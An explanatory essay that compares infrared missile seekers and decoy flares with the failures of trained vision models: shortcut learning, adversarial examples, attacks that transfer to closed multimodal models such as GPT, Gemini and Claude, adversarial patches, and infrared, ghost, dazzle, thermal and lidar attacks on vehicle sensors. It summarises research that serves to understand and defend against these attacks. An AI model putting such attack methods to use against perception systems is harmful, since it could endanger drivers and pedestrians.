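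White describes the usual test methods. In a captive test, the seeker stays attached to a van or an aircraft and views a real aircraft releasing real flares. The distance hardly changes, whereas a missile in flight closes on its target fast. A computer simulation can reproduce the approach, but it depends on models of the scene, the countermeasure and the missile. White warns that its results are only as good as the comparison with reality, which is slow and imperfect. If engineers have measured only American flares, the simulation will include only American flares.

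For a seeker that rejects decoys, White also wants testers to find out why it did or didn't follow the flare, not just whether it did. A missile may stay on the aircraft because its rejection feature worked or because the flare was too dim to attract any missile, and only the first result is evidence about the feature.

Live firing can also mislead, as developers of infrared jammers found in the early 1970s. American testers fired Redeye missiles, which use conical scanning, at a target drone carrying a jammer. The first 17 missed, and the 18th, fired with the jammer switched off, hit. The result raised hopes that jammers could defeat conical-scan seekers in general. But the misses were wide because the jamming saturated a part of the electronics that only the Redeye had. The Redeye also used a shorter wavelength, at which jammers could be relatively strong. Jamming made later conical-scan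 missiles miss less often and by smaller distances. The 18th shot was a good control that showed the jammer had caused the misses, but it could not show that the effect would transfer to other missiles.

Decoys are only one of the things that change between a test range and a war, as the Sidewinder's record over Vietnam showed. Infrared flares have no effect on the AIM-7 Sparrow, which is guided by radar, but its performance also fell in combat. The National Interest reports that it destroyed its target in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of shots during development and 50 to 60 per cent during operational tests, but hit with only 27 of 340 shots, or 8 per cent, early in the Vietnam War. A drop in combat performance is therefore weak evidence that decoys caused it.

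### The miss over Syria in 2017

Thirty years after the AIM-9P test, a much newer Sidewinder missed a much older aircraft, and several writers offered the same explanation.

Accounts of the downing of a Syrian Su-22 on 18 June 2017 agree on the main events. The Su-22 had bombed American-backed forces near Tabqah in northern Syria. Lieutenant Commander Michael Tremel of the US Navy, flying an F/A-18E, fired an AIM-9X at it from behind. The missile missed, although the AIM-9X has an imaging seeker and later counter-countermeasures than the AIM-9P. Tremel then destroyed the Su-22 with a radar-guided AIM-120, and the Syrian pilot ejected.

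The accounts disagree about flares. The Dupuy Institute's *New Details of Shoot Down* (2017) summarises a CNN report from three days after the shootdown, which attributed the miss to flares from the Su-22. The National Interest repeated this and retold Manclark's story, suggesting that the AIM-9X might have the same weakness. Popular Mechanics also speculated that the missile's designers had calibrated it against American flares. The military historian Christopher Lawrence repeated this theory in *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?* but wrote that he had no idea how plausible it was. Business Insider's *US Navy pilot explains how he shot down a Syrian fighter jet* attributes the flare explanation to Tremel, though not in a direct quotation.

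Tremel's quoted statements do not support it. At a naval aviators' convention in September 2017, he said that he had lost sight of the smoke trail and had "no idea what happened to the missile" (Seck, 2017, *'A Different Feeling'*). A year later he told Navy Times that he had thought at the time he might have been too close, or that the missile might have hit without its fuse setting off the warhead in time. Marine Corps Times also ran that story, as *The inside story of how a US Navy pilot shot down a Syrian jet* (2018). The only flares mentioned in either article are the ones he released during close passes meant to warn the Syrian pilot away.

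The War Zone's *Here's The Definitive Account Of The Syrian Su-22 Shoot Down* also covers the 2017 panel and notes that nobody on it mentioned Syrian flares. It concludes that the missile probably malfunctioned, since missiles are complex and go through years of hard landings on carrier decks. It adds that developers tested the AIM-9X against many types of decoy, but this argument is weaker because the AIM-9P had also done well against the decoys its designers had. Still, The War Zone is right that no public evidence shows flares caused the miss.

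According to The National Interest, 67 per cent of Sidewinder shots hit in the 1991 Gulf War, so a single miss does not need an unusual explanation. The cockpit recordings might show why the 2017 shot missed, but the Navy told The War Zone that they were classified. Flares may have caused it, and the AIM-9P test makes that plausible, but the miss cannot count as a second example of the failure seen in that test.

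### Shortcut learning

Trained models can also pass their tests using a rule that fails elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. In their simplest example, they trained a small neural network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by position rather than appearance.

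At least three rules fit the training pictures. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network used, just as a test with American flares cannot distinguish between the two seekers in the toy example. Training could not have taught the network which rule its makers wanted either, because all three gave the right answers.

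Shortcuts also appear in serious applications. One program detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there, while learning little about pneumonia itself.

A distribution shift, such as the one Sidewinder crews met over Vietnam, can expose reliance on a shortcut. In the hospital example, testing at new hospitals exposed the model's reliance on the token. In the AIM-9P test, Soviet flares exposed the missile's reliance on whatever it used to recognise American flares in particular.

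Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues found that large and varied datasets still contained many opportunities for shortcuts. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, a million more such photographs will not teach a network to recognise a cow on a beach. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes how networks tend to learn easy features instead of the ones that make up the object, as long as they can still classify the training examples correctly.

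Researchers have continued to study the problem even though networks have become far more capable since 2020. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) argue that shortcut learning is a common cause of several failures that researchers usually treat separately, including distribution shift and vulnerability to adversarial examples. They propose looking for shortcuts with methods from topology, the mathematics of shape. But they examine only two kinds of failure in detail, so the common cause remains a hypothesis.

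### When engineers choose the cue and when training does

Engineers who know why a cue works can predict when it will fail. The colour cue works because a small flare has to be hot to be bright, so they know to worry about a decoy that is bright enough without being so hot. Training a machine-learning model selects whatever cues separate the labelled examples. These can include fine patterns that people can barely see, and the developers don't get a list of them.

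Testing is therefore difficult for different reasons in the two fields. A missile designer can write down the assumption that foreign flares burn for about as long as American ones, but may have trouble getting a foreign flare to check it. In 1987, getting one depended on the loss of a Soviet aircraft in a war. A developer of image-recognition software can easily paste a cow onto a beach, but first has to suspect that the background affects recognition.

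Once engineers know which assumption failed, they can also change the rule that relied on it. Developers of a neural network usually have to change the training data or the network's design and train it again, and the new model may pick up another shortcut. The contrast is not absolute, because developers can rule out some shortcuts before training by their choice of network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which searches for the same patterns all over a picture, would not have learned the position rule for stars and moons.

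The AIM-9P's designers chose their cue deliberately, but they still assumed that the flares they had were representative of flares in general. A network makes the same mistake when it learns to recognize cows by the grass around them. Nothing in Manclark's account suggests that the Soviet makers designed their flares with this missile in mind. Ordinary differences between the two countries' flares were enough to defeat it.

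## How adversarial examples mislead a trained model

The Soviet flares that drew the AIM-9P off its target probably worked by chance. An adversarial example comes from a deliberate search for an input that a trained model gets wrong, and the search often succeeds with a change too small for people to notice. Researchers have known this for more than a decade, but they still do not agree on the cause, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

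### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in many networks, sets any negative total to zero before passing it on. Most of the parameters that training adjusts are weights. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the classifier reports the label with the highest score.

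A standard formula turns the scores into percentages. In a model with only two labels, a score of 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" becomes 73 per cent cat and 27 per cent dog. These percentages only restate the scores, though people often treat the higher one as the model's confidence. They must add up to 100 even if the picture shows neither animal. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. For 98 per cent of the noise pictures, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, and that probability averaged 93 per cent. The early seeker that followed Schirra's cigarette similarly could not register that none of the sources in view was an aircraft.

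### The attacker's problem

Training relies on a measure of error called the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high percentage. The training procedure keeps the pictures fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase it. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give the usual formal definition. With d for the change, the attacker's problem is to

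maximise L(x + d, θ, y), where no element of d is larger than ε

Here L is the loss, x the original picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and ε the bound on the change d. The adversarial example is x + d. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label and so also tries to lower the loss for that label.

Without the bound on pixel changes, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. The bound is meant to ensure that people would still give the picture its old label. It is a crude substitute for that requirement, because shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel can exceed the bound even though nobody would notice. For adversarial patches, researchers use a different bound that lets pixels change by any amount, but only inside a small area.

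In a white-box attack, the attacker can calculate whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would increase the loss. Developers use the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights during training. Blind trial and error would be hopeless, because even if each of the 150,528 numbers could only go up or down by a fixed amount, the number of possible combinations would have more than 45,000 digits.

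Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to such an attack. Salvatore and colleagues tested a network that correctly labels 95 per cent of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. When an attacker may change each number in a picture by up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale, the network labels none correctly. A network built to resist attacks still got 71 per cent right, but this is an upper limit because a stronger attack might lower it.

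### Small changes that add up

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because their components behave almost linearly, meaning that the output changes nearly in proportion to the input. Engineers prefer such components because they make networks easier to train. The proposal became one of the most popular explanations. Others had suspected that networks were vulnerable because their output varied in complicated ways between one training example and the next.

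The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a single score. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". To raise the score, the attacker increases every input with a positive weight and decreases every input with a negative one. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

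Suppose every weight has size 0.1 and every input moves by 0.01 in the worst direction. With 2 inputs, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.002, which would hardly ever change the answer. With 10,000 inputs, it shifts by 10. This can move the score from −5 to +5 and raise the percentage for "dog" from below 1 to above 99, even though each input still moves by only 0.01.

The effect depends on the direction of each change. If the 10,000 inputs each moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically shift by only about 0.1. A classifier can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail against a calculated change of the same size.

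Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, though people could still read the digits. The added pattern had no visible relation to 3s or 7s. They then applied the same one-step calculation to deep networks, where it is only an approximation, and one network misread 89 per cent of the altered digits.

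Later tests gave evidence against the idea that linearity is the main cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, found that networks do not behave linearly between a picture and its adversarial version, and that they are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks work better when they recalculate the direction after every small step than when they take one large step. In a linear model, the best direction would be the same everywhere, so recalculating it would gain nothing.

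The arithmetic still holds despite these objections, because many small effects can add up even in a network that is only roughly linear. But it does not explain why training produces weights that leave a model so vulnerable.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the pictures themselves. They define a feature as any number that a model can calculate from a picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. In their view, ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust, and training does nothing to stop a model from relying on them.

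Suppose a measure of ear shape is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, while a measure of fine texture is +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats. Either measure separates the animals perfectly in unaltered photographs. An attacker who can change each measure by 0.1 can give a dog the texture value of a cat, but can only lower its ear value to 0.9. Relying on the texture resembles shortcut learning, except that the texture keeps working as a cue on new photographs until someone attacks it.

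Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that an existing network put each one in a chosen wrong category, then relabelled each picture with that category. To a person, the pictures just looked wrongly labelled, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

When the wrong categories had been random, the new network got 63.3 per cent right, where guessing would have given 10 per cent. In a harder version, every picture from one category received the same wrong label, so anything visible in the pictures taught the network a wrong answer. It still got 43.7 per cent right. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to classify them. (A critic found that visible features could account for a small part of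 the first result, but this cannot explain the second.)

Several research groups published replies to the finding. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a 2020 essay, even the initially sceptical groups eventually repeated and extended it. The essay also raises the question of whether such patterns are real properties of objects or artefacts.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment with similar results, then measured how many attacks work this way. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If an attack on the first network changes a pattern that really helps to identify dogs, the other four should respond to it too. If they hardly respond, the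 attack has exploited a quirk of the first network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

| Largest change allowed, in steps out of 255 | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that hardly affected the siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Quirks of a single network account for most successful attacks when the attacker can change an image very little, but for almost none at the size of change researchers usually test. Examples that rely on these quirks are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured examples built to fool only one network, 86 per cent went back to the correct label, while 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. A network trained on relabelled examples of the fragile kind did no better than guessing on normal photographs,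 which supports the view that these examples contain no useful patterns. The measurements come from small pictures and one family of networks, so the proportions may differ in larger models.

Two newer explanations describe what happens inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. In their toy model, 100 features share 20 units, so each feature slightly activates others. This does little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their side effects add up. In the toy models, more sharing made networks easier to attack, and training on attacks reduced the sharing. For a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training on attacks reduced sharing, and only with an indirect measure.

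Salvatore and colleagues estimated the size of the set of pictures that a network confidently puts in one category. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions. Real photographs of one category vary in only about 10 to 20 of them. The pictures that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060, and most of these pictures look like noise. If the set fills nearly the whole space of possible pictures, every photograph of a dog is close to some picture that the network confidently labels "cat". Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attacks better. This is a correlation, and a smaller set may result from resistance rather than cause it.

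The toy tracker described earlier also responds the same way to many different scenes, but a designer can work out on paper which scenes those are. For a network, researchers have to sample these inputs by computer, and the samples rarely look like anything recognizable.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another, which is surprising at first. In an input space with 10,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost unrelated, with a typical correlation of about 0.01. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper, points out that a change that harms one model therefore has no obvious reason to harm another.

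An attack made for one model can also fool another, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar things. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear model on altered digits that both misread. The two models chose the same wrong digit 85 per cent of the time, while random choice among the nine wrong digits would give about 11 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures and found that attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

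Those experiments are dated because they used networks far weaker than current ones. Recent work concerns multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and answer in sentences. The companies that own the best ones keep the parameters secret, so outsiders have to attack them without that information, which is called a black-box attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack. The researchers developed it on several freely available image encoders, the part of a multimodal model that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. They altered one picture until the encoders' output resembled the output for a quite different picture, then showed the altered picture to commercial models. In the examples shown, these models described something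 like the second picture, although the altered one still looked like the first to people. The attack consistently did better than earlier ones against both open and closed models.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, another 2026 paper, shows the effect in GPT, Gemini and Claude models accessed through the web pages that ordinary customers use. All of them described an altered panda as a dog, and an altered pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. An altered bird had only a partial effect, with the models describing something metallic or like scissors. These examples are selected illustrations and do not give a success rate.

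Attacks built on a substitute model often fail to transfer to the model under attack. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks on object detectors, which locate and label each object in a scene, transferred poorly to detectors based on transformers, a newer network design. *Grounding-Driven Attack*, also from 2026, reports that simple transferred attacks work less well on commercial models than on open ones, because the substitute differs more from the commercial model.

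Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, studied attacks on models that match pictures to captions and found that making an attack more elaborate can be counterproductive. Their early, more complicated designs mainly improved success against the substitute model and hardly helped against others. A simpler design transferred better, partly because it dropped a stage that repeated work on the substitute. An attacker who tunes an attack too closely to the substitute makes much the same mistake as the AIM-9P's designers, who fitted their rejection rule to the flares they had.

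The results suggest that secrecy alone no longer keeps a model safe, but also that an attacker cannot count on success. The successes come from researchers who were presenting a new attack and could set every pixel directly. An attacker who has to work through a camera has less control over the image.

### The turtle and the toaster

The image a model receives from a camera varies with angle, distance and lighting, and a printer does not reproduce colours exactly. Early adversarial examples often stopped working under such changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by searching for a surface pattern that would mislead the model on average over many simulated views of an object. They then made the object with a colour 3D printer.

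The best-known result from Athalye and colleagues was a toy turtle altered to pass for a rifle, a label they had picked at random. They photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2, but recognised an unaltered copy every time. To people, the altered toy still looked like a turtle. A baseball altered to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photographs, and the classifier recognised it as a baseball in 10. These were white-box attacks on a single network of that period, and the researchers found that an object generally needs a larger alteration to fool the classifier in a wider range of conditions.

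In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) did not try to hide the change to the image. They designed a round, brightly coloured sticker to work against many backgrounds and in many positions, so the attacker need not know the scene in advance. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence.

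The patch also worked on models not used in its design, though less easily. Brown and colleagues developed one version on four networks and tested it on a fifth, where reliable success took a much larger patch than earlier attacks tailored to one picture. The patch fooled a phone recognition app, also not used in the design, only when it filled a large part of the view.

"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) describes a printed patch that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster. A photograph may show several objects, but the classifier has to give one label, so it learns to pick the most prominent. Brown and colleagues expected that a system that labels each object separately would call the patch a toaster and still recognize the banana. Later patches did interfere with the detection of other objects. Winter and colleagues list some that make detectors miss people, and one that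 hides an object without overlapping it. They left patches out of their own benchmark, however, so their finding that attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors may not apply to patches.

### Whether a patch is a kind of flare

Infrared seekers and image classifiers both rely on a proxy for their target. The seeker follows heat because aircraft are hot, and the classifier relies on patterns that appeared with the label "dog" in its training pictures. An attacker can therefore mislead the seeker with a hot decoy, and the classifier with a picture that contains those patterns but no dog.

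A flare's designer reasons from physics that a seeker following an engine's heat should be drawn away by a hotter object. The seeker's designer can use the same reasoning to predict that flares will work, and anyone nearby can see one burning. Someone attacking a classifier needs no such theory. A computer finds a change to the input that misleads the classifier by adjusting thousands of numbers together. The change may be invisible, and researchers still can't fully explain why it works.

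A simple flare works against seekers that its designer never examined, because all early seekers followed heat. The Redeye jammer worked less well against other missiles because it exploited a peculiarity of the Redeye. In this respect, the flare resembles an attack on features that many models share, while the jammer resembles an adversarial bug. But engineers could have predicted the flare's wide effect from the seekers' design, whereas the transfer of attacks between neural networks came as a surprise.

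This contrast arguably holds only for invisible changes, because a patch works much like a flare. It is large and easy to see, and it competes with the real object to determine the machine's response. Just as a flare outshines the engine it imitates, the toaster patch has a stronger effect than an ordinary toaster. When Brown and colleagues inserted a picture of a real toaster into the same scenes as a control, it changed the classifier's answer far less often than the patch did.

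The objection is right about how a patch acts on the machine, but the same control experiment shows a difference between patches and flares. Anyone who knows that a seeker follows heat can tell from an infrared picture that a flare will attract it. Knowing that a classifier recognises toasters would lead someone to expect a picture of a real toaster to work best, but the patch works better. The patch exceeds a toaster in a quantity that exists only in the network's weights, and nobody had a name for that quantity or a way to measure it before the search found the patch.

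An attack on a physical object doesn't have to be conspicuous, either. Brown and colleagues disguised their patch as a tie-dye design and it remained largely effective, while the turtle needed no separate patch. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a 2022 survey, describes a trade-off between how easily people can identify a patch and how well it works. But being noticed matters only if someone is watching and understands what the patch is for. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without a person checking each picture, and that people who see the patch may take it for art.

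Missile designers knew that a flare had to be small, hot and bright, so they could list how it had to differ from an aircraft. Nobody has a comparable list for adversarial patches. One patch may look like a tie-dye circle and another like a turtle's shell.

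## Light and heat used against cameras and other sensors

A printed patch only reflects the light that falls on it, but an attacker can also direct light or heat at a camera, much as an aircraft's crew directs a lamp or laser at a missile. These attacks are the closest test of the comparison, because cameras and missile seekers both focus radiation onto a detector. The physics is the same up to that point, but the processing that follows is different.

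### From lens to model

A camera-based system handles light in four stages. The lens focuses it, sometimes through a filter that removes unwanted wavelengths. The detector, a grid of light-sensitive elements, converts the brightness at each point into a number, up to some maximum. Image processing then adjusts the contrast and corrects for the detector's faults. Finally, a trained model finds and labels the objects in the picture.

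An early seeker also has a telescope, a filter and a detector, but its electronics turn the signal straight into a direction without producing a picture or labels.

An attack on the lens, the detector or the image processing damages the picture before the model receives it. The model may then work as intended and still give the wrong answer. Retraining may not help much, since the model cannot recover details that were lost earlier. An attack on the model itself leaves the lens, detector and image processing working normally.

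### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

The silicon detectors in ordinary cameras respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of human vision. A filter can block this light, but makers of car cameras often leave the filter out because it reduces sensitivity at night. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) cast near-infrared patterns, invisible to drivers, onto traffic signs to make a model misread the signs.

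With earlier infrared attacks, an attacker could cause an error but not choose which one. Zimmer and colleagues tried to cause specific errors, such as making the model read a 100 km/h speed limit sign as 30 km/h. They used only the model's output scores, without knowing its parameters, and made ten patterns for each target error. The table gives the success rates.

| Aim of the attack | Indoors | Outdoors | From a car at 30 km/h |
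|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 100% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Higher speed limit | 100% | 80% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 85.7% |

The indoor and outdoor figures are shares of the ten patterns, so each pattern counts for 10 percentage points. The moving-car figures are shares of video frames. They matter because a car could ignore a wrong reading that lasted one frame, but here most frames produced the same wrong reading.

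The researchers also lit the signs with unpatterned infrared light, and the model still read them correctly. This control shows that the attack works without dazzling the camera. The detector registers the light accurately and the picture stays clear, but the model misreads it. In simulation, patterns made for one model also caused errors in three others, at rates between 56 and 77 per cent.

Daylight limits the attack because the infrared pattern has to stand out against the other light on the sign. The outdoor tests took place in a car park at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of a heavily overcast day. The attack also needs a camera without an infrared filter and a car that relies on cameras alone. Zimmer and colleagues tested public models, not any car maker's own system. They informed Mercedes, Tesla, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye and two makers of camera sensors about the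 attack.

A missile designer faces the same decision about filters. A wider band lets in more of the target's radiation, but also gives an opponent more wavelengths to use. In cars, blocking near-infrared light makes the camera less effective at night, when a driver may need the most help.

### False images from reflections in the lens

Bright light reflects back and forth between the glass surfaces inside a lens and forms pale spots elsewhere in the picture. These spots, called ghosts, can appear in photographs taken towards the sun. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) found that a projector could put a small picture inside a ghost. Because the ghost appears away from its source, the projector can stand to one side without blocking the camera's view of the road.

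The camera's automatic exposure helps the attacker. When strong light enters the lens and forms a ghost image there, the camera reduces its exposure, which darkens the real scene more than the ghost.

Success depended on how much the attacker knew. When Man and colleagues knew the camera but not the model, they projected pictures of traffic signs. The model output the intended sign in 41 per cent of trials at one metre but in 10 per cent at five metres, because the ghost was then too coarse to show a recognisable sign. Making the model misread a real sign was harder and never worked at five metres. With white-box knowledge of the model, the researchers could calculate patterns that worked even when coarse, and success in the laboratory reached 100 per cent at short range.

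Outdoors, with the camera on the bonnet of a car about four metres away, the attack failed completely at noon. It succeeded in 51 per cent of trials at dusk and 43 per cent at night. Some misreadings were much easier to cause than average, and at dusk and at night the model classified a stop sign as a yield sign every time. The light at noon measured about 40,000 lux, some forty times the level in the outdoor tests of infrared patterns. Those patterns may therefore also fail in full sun, unless the attacker has a much stronger light source.

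The attack is harder on a moving car because the attacker must keep tracking the camera as it approaches so that the ghost covers the sign almost exactly in the picture. An aircraft's directional laser must track a missile in the same way. A pattern on the sign itself needs no tracking and can affect every susceptible camera that passes.

### Dazzle and image trackers

Dazzle acts on the detector. *Laser dazzling* (Steinvall, 2023) describes small laser dazzlers as a threat to sensors in every band from visible light to thermal infrared. Permanent damage usually takes much more energy. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) reports that silicon detectors are typically damaged only at a million to a billion times the light level that saturates them, so a laser far too weak to harm a camera can still blank out part of its picture.

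Many image trackers use template matching. They store a small picture of the target, compare it with each part of a new frame and move to the best match. Suppose three neighbouring points on the target have brightnesses of 2, 7 and 4, on a scale that stops at 10. The tracker searches the next frame for the same rise and fall in brightness. If a laser adds 20 to every point, all three read 10, and so would any other object in the same place. The tracker loses the pattern that identified the target, just as a reticle seeker loses the variation that gave it the target's direction when its detector saturates.

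A steady laser spot can also help the tracker because it marks the light's source, and a tracker that cannot match the target may follow the spot instead. Engineers call this home-on-jam, and an aircraft's infrared lamp carries the same risk. Lewis, Borghgraef and Vandewal (2023), in *The disruptive impact of dynamic laser dazzling on template matching algorithms*, studied the problem on a thermal imager by placing aircraft-like silhouettes at the laser spot. They report promising results from dazzle that varies over time and across the picture. They judged success by how well the template matched, which is only indirect evidence of how a missile in flight would behave.

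Peng and colleagues tried to protect the camera by placing a patterned optical plate in front of the lens and using a trained network to repair the picture. The plate spreads laser light out, so less of it falls on any one point of the detector. It also blurs the scene, so the network sharpens the picture, removes noise and fills in any area that is still saturated.

In simulation, the system worked against lasers up to a million times the saturation level, and the repaired pictures were on average 10.1 per cent closer to the originals than those from an earlier plate. But the researchers did not test whether the repaired pictures helped a tracker or an object detector work better. The plate deserves more trust than the network because it preserves information by preventing saturation, while the network infers what a saturated area contained. Peng and colleagues trained the network partly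 to make pictures look realistic, so it could fill a saturated area with convincing but incorrect detail, such as empty road.

### Thermal cameras and their image processing

Thermal cameras, like heat-seeking missiles, detect the infrared that warm objects emit. Several developers of self-driving vehicles have added them to detect people at night and in fog. In *The Heat is On*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues showed that an ordinary heat source can make a system using these cameras miss a pedestrian or report one who is not there. The attacker needs some knowledge of the camera but none of the model that processes its images.

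The main weakness is in the step that sets the contrast. A thermal detector measures a wide range of values, and the camera has to fit them into the 256 brightness levels of a normal picture. The simplest method is

brightness = 255 × (reading − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coolest part of a scene reads 100, a pedestrian 140 and the warmest object 150. If the processing stretches this range over a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the pedestrian gets 255 × 40 / 50 = 204 and stands out clearly. Adding a hot object that reads 1,120 lowers the pedestrian's brightness to 255 × 40 / 1,020 = 10, almost as dark as the background. The detector still measures the pedestrian's unchanged warmth correctly, but nearly the whole scale now covers the gap between the pedestrian and the hot object.

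Real cameras use more elaborate methods that reserve contrast for the temperatures most common in the scene. When temperatures in a scene vary widely, however, these methods behave much like the simple formula. At a typical setting, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found this condition in 19 to 61 per cent of the pictures in three public collections, with no attacker involved.

Calibration is the second weak point. Each element of a thermal detector drifts as it warms up, so the camera regularly estimates the error and subtracts it. If a hot object stays in view during calibration, the camera treats some of the object's heat as error. It keeps subtracting that heat after the object has gone, which leaves a dark shape in the picture until the next calibration. When the hot object had a human outline, detection models still detected a pedestrian minutes after the object had gone.

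Thermal lenses also produce ghosts, and these keep the shape of the heat source more faithfully than ghosts in ordinary cameras do.

In road tests at 40 km/h, the contrast attack made detection models miss a real pedestrian in 93 to 100 per cent of the images from two cameras. With a third camera the rate was 43 to 78 per cent, perhaps because its maker uses a different processing method. The calibration attack produced false pedestrians in at least 92, 84 and 55 per cent of images, depending on the camera. Ghosts were much less reliable in motion, and even at walking pace they fooled the three models in 76, 28 and 24 per cent of images.

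Most of these tests used a small heat source within a few metres of the camera, and larger sources would be harder to hide. But exhaust pipes and engines are also hot, so they could cause similar errors by accident.

Adding an ordinary camera did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two models that combine thermal and visible pictures. Ghosts added only to the thermal pictures still produced false pedestrians in 98 and 91 per cent of images. The researchers attribute the result for one model to a design for night driving, which favours the thermal picture because visible pictures are poor in the dark.

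Changes to the processing worked better. One new method ignores sudden peaks of heat when setting the contrast, and cut the loss in detection accuracy from 50 to 4 per cent. Another stops the calibration from absorbing heat that keeps increasing at the same point. The researchers tested these changes with the same kind of heat source they had used in the attacks, so the results do not show how well the changes would withstand an attacker who had studied them.

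The jammer that defeated the Redeye missile also exploited the electronics behind the detector. The results from the third thermal camera suggest that, as with that jammer, an attack that works against one design may not work against another. In both fields, testing only the detector or only the final decision can miss a weakness between them.

### False returns in lidar

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. These measurements form a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points that shows the surfaces around the vehicle. Because lidar depends on pulses coming back, an attacker can send it false ones. In this respect it resembles radar more than a passive infrared seeker.

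False pulses can add an object to the point cloud, and interference can remove a real one. *ATLAS* (2026) provides simulated attacks of both kinds, based on 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each and more than 460,000 point clouds. It is meant for detectors that combine successive scans. Because these detectors keep a memory of recent scans, the simulations separate the start of an attack from its later effects, when false points have built up in that memory. To keep the removal attacks realistic, *ATLAS* bases the share of points an attacker can remove on earlier physical experiments.

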